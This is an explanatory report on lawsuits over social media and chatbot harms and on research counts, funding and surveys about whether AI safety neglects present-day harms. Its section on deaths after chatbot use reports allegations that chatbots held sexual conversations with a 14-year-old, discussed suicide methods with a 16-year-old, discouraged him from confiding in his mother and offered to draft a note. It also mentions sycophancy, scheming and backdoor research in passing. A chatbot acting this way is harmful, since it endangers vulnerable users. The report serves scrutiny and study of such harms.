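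That evidence came in May, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, which it argued a court may order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and decided that the pollution was psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children. He found that Meta's platforms were "a cause of and substantial contributing factor to" the state's youth mental health crisis.

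He relied heavily on Zachary Ward, an expert in health science who testified for the state. Ward used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils, adjusted for the other influences it recorded, and a review of the research. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of all those with a concern. That implies nearly half of the state's children had one, so the category must be broad. Ward attributed 26% of depression symptoms, 20% of anxiety symptoms, and 40% of disordered eating in middle schools to social media.

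These effects are large compared with those in the published experiments. If 30% of pupils have symptoms of depression and social media accounts for 26% of those cases, the share would be 22% without it. Assuming the underlying scores follow a bell curve, social media has worsened the average pupil's score by about 0.24 SD. The effect was 0.06 SD in the largest trial of quitting and 0.085 SD when Facebook arrived at American colleges. Ward's estimate could be right, since it covers all social media and children who have used it for years. But a survey taken at one time can't rule out reverse causation, whatever it adjusts for.

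Three of Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively shown that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid called their analysis too restrictive. He had good legal reason, because a civil claim doesn't need definitive proof, and under New Mexico's standard a cause "need not be the only explanation" for a harm. He also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients. That seems a weak reason to prefer the state's witnesses on causation, since psychiatrists see the children who became ill and not those who used Instagram without trouble.

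The ruling is about Meta, but most of the evidence on mental health was about social media in general. Biedscheid acknowledged that other companies share the responsibility. He cited a survey in which 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. He also noted testimony that criminals carry out sexual extortion mainly on Snapchat. He thought Meta still had to address its part of the problem.

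A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He also limited under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month, required Meta to hide their like counts by default, and barred adults from messaging children they aren't connected to. These changes will stay in force for five years under court supervision, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice.

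The order does not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, the features that critics most often call addictive. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Biedscheid reasoned that restricting them for Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that also use them. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features do the most damage, and that the evidence for any single feature will be weaker than for the combination.

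Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the nuisance ruling. In October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay another $25 billion, after a jury found it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech.

### One woman's case

On 25 March, the day after the first New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she constantly compared herself with other people, ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

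Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury a Meta document that read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, pointed to medical records that indicated abuse at home. They also stressed that K.G.M.'s own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems.

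The jury voted ten to two for K.G.M. In California, nine votes are enough in a civil case. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta contains seven questions, and the answer to each was yes:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was its negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
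4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn them adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have warned them?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%.

None of the seven questions is about teenagers' mental health in general. The jury could be right about K.G.M. even if Instagram had no effect on the average teenager, because it can badly hurt some teenagers even when the average effect is zero. Social media could also harm teenagers on average without having caused a particular plaintiff's depression. Even on Ward's estimate for New Mexico, it accounts for about a quarter of depressed pupils' symptoms, so a depressed teenager picked at random probably would have been depressed anyway.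 A plaintiff therefore needs evidence from her own life, such as when she started using the apps, how much she used them and what else was going wrong. K.G.M.'s jury heard weeks of this evidence, and two jurors still weren't persuaded.

In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) and other outlets reported. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

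K.G.M.'s case was the first of several test cases, which lawyers use to estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth, and none of the later ones has produced a verdict. The next two young people chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, of claims by two teenagers, reached jury selection in late October. Meta settled with both, and Snap, the last company left, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). A single verdict cannot show how often juries would side with such plaintiffs, and companies have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose.

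### The settlement with the states

Meta settled its largest case before a jury could decide it. Twenty-nine states had sued in federal court in 2023, accusing Meta of designing features that hook children, lying about the risks and collecting data on under-13s without their parents' consent. The trial of the first four states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, and Florida and New Mexico did not join the deal.

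The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes that Meta must make for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, by default
- no display of like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
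- the option of a feed that isn't personalised
- stronger age checks, and an independent auditor with access to company data

If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. States Newsroom's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that about 30% of the money also depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting comparable measures and making their own payments. The condition suits Meta, which doesn't want to lose teenagers to its rivals. Some research also supports it, since people who left Facebook or Instagram in the largest quitting trial mostly switched to other apps.

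Meta did not admit wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that the settlement sets no legal standard of care outside the participating states and leaves individuals and schools free to sue. In June, Rogers had refused to dismiss the states' claims, but only because the facts about deception and harmful design were in dispute. No court has since resolved that dispute.

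The size of the payment doesn't show who would have won, either. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta had estimated possible penalties of up to $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts thought unlikely if not impossible. If Meta took that figure seriously, a 1.2% chance of losing that much would have justified paying $17 billion. Spread over ten years, the payment comes to less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year.

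### The objection from free speech

Section 230, an American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided this protection by suing over design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick, a critic of Meta, argues that design and content cannot be separated. He imagines an Instagram with the same features but only videos of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, he argues, so the harm must come from the posts. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who regards choices about how to present other people's posts as editorial decisions. Every search engine and forum makes such choices, and Masnick fears that small sites could not afford to defend theirs in court.

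The example shows that design does no harm without content, but design may still contribute to harm when there is content. Some features, such as a notification that wakes a child at two in the morning, can do damage almost regardless of the content. Goldman's point is much stronger against liability for ranking, because a recommendation algorithm selects which posts people see, as an editor does. A court that held a company liable for showing a lawful post too prominently would come close to holding it liable for the post itself.

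Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to the states' settlement for a different reason. She told States Newsroom that it will subject all users to intrusive age checks and restrict every child regardless of the child's needs. Biedscheid himself found that social media helps members of marginalised groups who lack support offline, and some of them are teenagers who will now be limited to two hours a day.

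The companies also dispute causation. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Research mostly supports this claim for the population as a whole, but the claim is a weaker defence against an individual plaintiff, who has to show only that the app was a substantial factor among others.

### Deaths after chatbot use

A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker has more trouble arguing that someone else is responsible for them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that it had sexual conversations with him and urged him to "come home" in its last messages. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go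 ahead and declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. A judge assumes at that point that the allegations are true, so the decision did not establish why Sewell died. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their complaint, ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody stepped in. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It later denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed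 its safeguards, and that he had been suicidal before he used it.

Chat logs are unusually good evidence because they preserve what the chatbot wrote and when. If the Raines' quotations are accurate, the replies were dangerous whatever else was going on in Adam's life, and research on sycophancy gives a plausible reason why a chatbot would go along with a user in despair. The logs alone can't show whether he would have lived without ChatGPT. The two cases also don't show how common such deaths are, since a family is likely to sue only if it finds the conversations.

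### Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission had an easier task with Amazon because it didn't have to prove anything about anyone's mind. In 2023 it sued the company for signing people up to Prime, its paid membership, without their clear consent and making it hard to leave. Amazon staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The commission counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process.

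In September 2025, shortly before the trial, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before telling them the terms of Prime. Amazon settled the rest of the case days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, and to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

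A court found one violation, but the claim that Amazon deliberately trapped its members remains an allegation. The 35 million is an estimate of how many people could get a refund, and some of them no doubt wanted Prime. Unlike teenagers who lost sleep, customers who might have lost money could be identified and repaid, because the company had records of sign-ups and cancellations.

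## How much AI safety work addresses present harms

Several teams have counted research papers and traced co-authorship to measure how much AI safety work addresses present-day harms. The rest of the evidence comes from company policies, government institutes and funders' accounts.

### Safety papers now outnumber ethics papers

Silva and Oduro published the largest count in November 2026. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability (such as making image recognition robust to noise) or everything else. A second model checked the 8,374 papers that appeared to be about safety or ethics and removed those where that concern was only a minor part, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

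Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In 2025 it passed ethics, which had 1,213 papers. Ethics grew too. Its yearly output had nearly quadrupled since 2020, and its share stayed between 5% and 7%.

The two kinds of paper differ greatly in what they mention and what evidence they use:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract | 11.3% | 77.8% |
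| Use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only about 17 safety papers in six years drew on a system that people were using. The share of safety abstracts that mention harm to people rose only slightly as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25.

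An abstract counted as mentioning harm if even one sentence did so. But Silva and Oduro told the model to ignore general references to "harmful content", and to ignore catastrophic risk if the abstract named no other harm. A paper on stopping chatbots from helping to build a biological weapon could therefore count as not mentioning harm to people. The rule is sensible for measuring attention to present-day harms, but the other 89% of safety papers may still include work on protecting people.

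### What the papers are about

Three technical subjects account for 72% of the 2,182 AI safety conference papers. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) has 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 422, and training models to behave as intended has 398. Only 28 papers are mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI systems, or "control" (limiting the damage an untrustworthy system could do), which doesn't fit some critics' picture of a field preoccupied with doomsday.

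Much of this work could help with either kind of harm. A method for explaining a model's answers might one day expose a scheming system, and might also reveal why hiring software marks down certain applicants. Few researchers present such methods that way. Only 2% of interpretability abstracts mention harm to people, compared with 22% of red-teaming abstracts.

The figure of 28 is probably too low as a measure of interest in catastrophe. The count puts each paper under one main subject, so a paper on interpretability counts as interpretability even if its author's main concern is scheming. The count also leaves out preprints and blog posts.

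AI ethics papers also rarely cover some present harms. Only 27 of the 4,226 are mainly about surveillance and policing, and 25 are about AI in public agencies, compared with 949 on privacy and 883 on whether systems distribute things like jobs and loans fairly. The study's twenty ethics subjects don't include addictive design, manipulation or mental health. Economists, psychologists and political scientists do most of the research on those harms. The criticism that AI safety ignores wrongful arrests or compulsive scrolling therefore largely applies to AI ethics too, at least at these ten conferences.

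### How far the definitions decide the result

Silva and Oduro defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, because AI companies use roughly that definition in their own policies. They defined ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups. The model was therefore likely to class a paper about harm to people as ethics, so part of the gap between 11.3% and 77.8% follows from these definitions. The model recorded mentions of harm separately, but only after sorting the papers.

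The results change greatly under a broader definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller classified papers from many of the same conferences and counted work on robustness as safety. Of the papers they labeled safety, 1,882 were also in Silva and Oduro's collection, but Silva and Oduro had classified only 27% of these as safety. They had put most of the others in reliability or general machine learning. The two teams agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

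Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a still broader definition, under which nearly all the ethics papers would count as safety. The neglect would then largely disappear without anyone doing more work on present-day harms. They think the choice of definition matters because a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and whom governments consult.

Silva and Oduro's findings on race are their best answer to the problem of definitions. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, however they were classified, only 3 describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety. The three ethics conferences published 55% of these 254 papers, but only 2.5% of all the papers. Some of the 254 found that a safety measure was itself doing harm, but still presented this as an ethics problem. For example, filters for toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English. Among the safety papers, 8 mention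 race and none names a Black community, although these counts again depend partly on the sorting rules.

Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is classed as "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who suffers, not on how severely. Their data fit that explanation, but counting papers can't distinguish it from a more mundane one, that researchers send papers about race to the conferences whose reviewers know the subject.

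The labels look reliable enough for the larger contrasts. Silva and Oduro reran samples with another developer's model and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for identifying safety and ethics papers and 0.70 for mentions of harm, but only 0.46 for whether the concern was a main aim of the paper, so the totals of 2,182 and 4,226 are rather uncertain. One of the two researchers then checked 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's label in 96 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, where both could have made the same mistake.

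### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration, using 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They searched the papers for keywords typical of each field. Authors whose papers contained only safety keywords counted as safety specialists, those with only ethics keywords as ethics specialists, and everyone else as mixed. A tie links two people who have written a paper together. The main measure was:

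same-community share = (safety–safety ties + ethics–ethics ties) ÷ (those ties + safety–ethics ties)

The result was 83.1%. If specialists had chosen their co-authors at random, it would have been about 51%, so the separation is real.

The formula leaves out ties to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller don't spell this out, but their overall figure matches their separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if those ties are excluded. Of the authors they analysed, all of whom had at least two papers, 51% were mixed, so the 83.1% describes only ties among the other half. But a single keyword from the other list could make someone mixed, so the 51% doesn't show that half of these researchers work seriously on both subjects.

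Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between safety and ethics depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors appear in 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the fields.

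Separate teams are weak evidence of neglect, because each may be doing its job well. It is more useful to ask whether there are problems that neither group addresses.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for present-day problems in 3,555 papers on AI ethics and safety. The ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, and the safety papers included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which other counts leave out. Both sets of papers covered explaining what models do, flawed benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. Only the ethics papers used terms such as injustice, facial recognition and lack of recourse against a decision, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, came up only in the safety papers.

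Some harms appear under different names in the lists of safety risks and ethics risks. For example, the safety list includes sycophancy and the ethics list includes emotional over-reliance on AI, though the same chatbot can cause both.

An AI model then rated how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions. It rated 95.4% of the papers as not engaging in any depth, although 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers at least mentioned the other field. Only 59 papers seriously combined the two sets of concerns. Thirty-two rejected the other field's approach, and ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

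The 95.4% figure is less bad than it sounds, because some papers, for example one on a faster way to test image classifiers, have no particular reason to discuss the dispute. The ratings are also rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was modest (kappa of 0.48 and 0.38 on the two rating scales). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings.

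### Company research on products in use

AI companies know more than anyone else about how people use chatbots, so what they publish matters. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched generative AI papers dated January 2020 to March 2025 for subjects that matter once a product is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

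Only 4% of the company papers covered any of these subjects. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues found 6 company papers and 16 university papers on how AI influences behaviour. None of these papers was about addiction or relationships between people and chatbots.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which are about making the technology work better. Research on safety and reliability of every kind made up only 16%. The count also depended on keywords. "Addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" counted as terms for influence on behaviour, but "loneliness" and "dependence" did not, so the search could easily miss a study like OpenAI's trial of ChatGPT with MIT. "Reward-hacking" also counted, although it usually refers to a model exploiting flaws in its training.

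Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and an ideology of existential risk. Companies have an obvious reason not to publish evidence that could help someone sue them. But universities, which don't sell chatbots, did little better, at 6%. Something that also affects universities must therefore be part of the explanation, most likely that outsiders can't get the data. Strauss and colleagues also make this point, and want companies to give accredited researchers access to records of how people use their systems.

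### Company rules and government institutes

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy naming the model capabilities that trigger extra safeguards. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A minority also cover harms such as discrimination and child sexual exploitation. Silva and Oduro give two examples. NVIDIA's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory ethics committee review, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

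This is good evidence that the most prominent company rules to come out of AI safety mostly leave out present-day harms, though the companies may have other rules about them. Frameworks set thresholds, which suit abilities that a model either has or lacks, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Discrimination has no such threshold, and companies may handle it through usage policies and ordinary testing. But a framework can commit a company to holding back a model, and few companies have made that kind of promise about discrimination.

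Companies have moved in opposite directions on manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it would address the problem through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation later that year. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from February 2026, also tested models for persuasion and manipulation as one of seven severe risks, and found that newer reasoning models were much better at it than their predecessors.

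Google DeepMind's category is narrower than its name suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models "potentially being misused in ways that could reasonably result in large scale harm". That would include a propaganda campaign, but probably not a companion app that makes lonely users feel guilty for leaving, since nobody is misusing the app.

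Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics of AI safety could fairly take this as confirmation that discrimination was no longer a priority. But the new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, crimes that people already commit with AI. Researchers at the institute also worked on the largest experiment on political persuasion by chatbots (Hackenburg et al.).

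The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers a wider range of risks than most company frameworks. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. So one of the most official documents with "AI safety" in its title covers much of what critics say the field leaves out. But governments can ignore the report, while a company that publishes a framework has at least promised to act on it.

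### Where the money goes

The largest private funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

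Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the giving of 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

Philanthropy for present-day harms has no similar running total. The nearest large counterpart is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. The MacArthur Foundation announced the coalition's plans in October 2025 in *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

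| Source of money | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| All 13 funders on Manifund's list | Mainly AI safety, with some work on neighbouring subjects | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 |
| Humanity AI | Democracy, education, culture, work and security | $500 million over five years |

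On these figures, AI safety receives about 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI gives in an average year. The true ratio of AI safety funding to funding for present-day harms could be quite different. Some of the 2026 amounts are targets or estimates, and Manifund warns that some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Manifund also expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme on AI resilience covers AI's impact on young people as well as biological and cyber risks. Some of Humanity AI's money goes to arts and education rather than present-day harms. The table also leaves out civil liberties groups, children's charities and everyone else who worked on these problems before Humanity AI existed.

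In May 2026 Humanity AI announced its first grants from a shared fund, worth more than $18 million in total, including $10 million for an open call that had yet to begin. According to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, each received $500,000. Coefficient Giving gave 320 times as much, $160 million, to one new alignment organisation, Resolution. Alignment research needs expensive computers, and alignment organisations compete with AI companies for staff, so equal grants wouldn't buy equal amounts of work, but this can explain at most a small part of the difference.

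Coefficient Giving also runs Project Tailwind, which looks for people to start new AI safety organisations and offers the largest of them $200 million or more. Manifund reports that it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, which would exclude a proposal to audit police face searches.

Public spending is even harder to compare. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI institute, and the institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of more than £27 million, partly from companies and charities. Governments deal with present-day harms mainly through regulators, police and courts, which rarely report how much they spend on digital technology. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has a budget of roughly $400 million a year, but much of that goes on mergers and ordinary fraud. Court orders are another source of money, and the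 $420 million that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay for treatment is more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Counting only philanthropy therefore understates the money that goes to addressing present-day harms.

### Work that doesn't fit the complaint

Some AI safety researchers study present-day harms. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known in the field, helped run the simulations in which feeds changed users' tastes. Strauss and colleagues name Anthropic's research on sycophancy and Google DeepMind's research on the social effects of AI as exceptions to the gap they found. After their count ended, Anthropic published its analysis of conversations with Claude, and OpenAI published its estimates of how many ChatGPT users are in distress.

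Sycophancy is a present-day harm and also a small case of the misalignment that safety researchers fear in more capable systems. Even researchers who care only about the long term therefore have a professional reason to work on it, and users who get honest advice as a result benefit whatever the researchers' motive.

These examples are weaker evidence about the AI safety community than about AI companies, which have other motives. OpenAI published its estimates two months after Adam Raine's parents sued it. A company that studies distress among its customers may be trying to avoid more lawsuits, and might do this research even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

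Most of the examples also concern chatbots, which safety researchers already work on. A researcher who knows how to train a language model can make it flatter users less. That skill does little for a family that a benefits agency has wrongly accused of fraud, or for someone in jail because a detective trusted a face match. The claim that AI safety neglects present harms is much stronger for surveillance and automated decisions than for chatbots.

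## Does concern about long-term risk crowd out present harms?

A research community can ignore a problem without stopping anyone else from working on it, so counts of papers and grants alone aren't enough to test the distraction claim. Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote the *Gender Shades* audit, argued in October 2023 that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important diverts money and lawmakers' attention from existing ones. Other critics worry that it also diverts the public's attention. But concern has no fixed supply, so someone can start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about deepfakes. Lawmakers' time for hearings and foundations' money are limited.

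### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. Each headline came with opening lines, and ChatGPT had rewritten both from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or the impact they would have. Only the third experiment included all three ratings.

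Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their ratings of immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised them slightly. Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, and the published figures imply a 95% range of about −0.2 to 0.4. This range is consistent with a slight distraction, but not with one as large as in the second experiment.

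Ratings are a lenient test, because a participant can give every harm a nine. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Worrying about a harm is also different from doing something about it. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial that measured 3,467 British adults' willingness to act after they read about different harms from AI, eleven in all. Environmental damage moved people most, scoring 100 on the group's index, while job losses scored 58 and extinction scored lowest at 14, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global*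 (2026), which carries the group's own account. The top score of 100 suggests that the index ranks the messages against one another, so a 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing takes only a moment.

Social Change Lab's Manifund proposal for the research, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the group's funders. That fund supports campaigns against data centres, so the ranking suits it. But the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a convenient analysis. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by another team, reports a similar result for extinction. In its message test with 1,063 people, existential risk came last in every demographic group.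 Jobs and children came top, so the two tests disagree about how well job losses mobilise people.

If warnings about extinction do so little to motivate people to act, they are probably not drawing many campaigners away from other causes. Neither ranking rules out distraction, though, because stories about extinction can take up news coverage even if they don't move readers. Social Change Lab also found that reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. Concern about one harm seems to spread to another, at least from warfare to extinction.

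### What AI researchers worry about

In April 2026 *Nature* reported that only about 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey emailed to 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints in June and July 2024. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but it analyses answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 answers.

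| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Manipulation | 1.9% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% figure for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. But they sorted the answers into about fifty categories, which makes nearly every worry look rare. Bias is hardly more common than existential risk, and that doesn't mean researchers think discrimination is unimportant. "Alignment and control", the central subject of AI safety, was also a separate category. Adding it and "advanced AI" to existential risk gives 9.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one of these categories. The person who did most of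 the sorting acknowledged in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement had shaped the categories. The answers also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out.

Surveys that ask for probabilities give a very different impression. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, or 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control AI. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions assume researchers have special knowledge of the future and hide the researchers' uncertainty. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained in Scientific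 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that at least one survey should establish whether most researchers consider extinction a concern.

The two results are compatible, because people can believe a catastrophe is possible without naming it as their main worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked them to pick their three main concerns for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8%. Yet according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the same panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within those five years.

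Survey answers also depend on who is surveyed. In a February 2026 survey of attendees at a summit on existential security, the median estimate among 59 respondents was a 25% chance that humanity would be extinct or permanently disempowered by 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders* pointed out that people worried mainly about present-day AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

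### What followed the warnings of 2023

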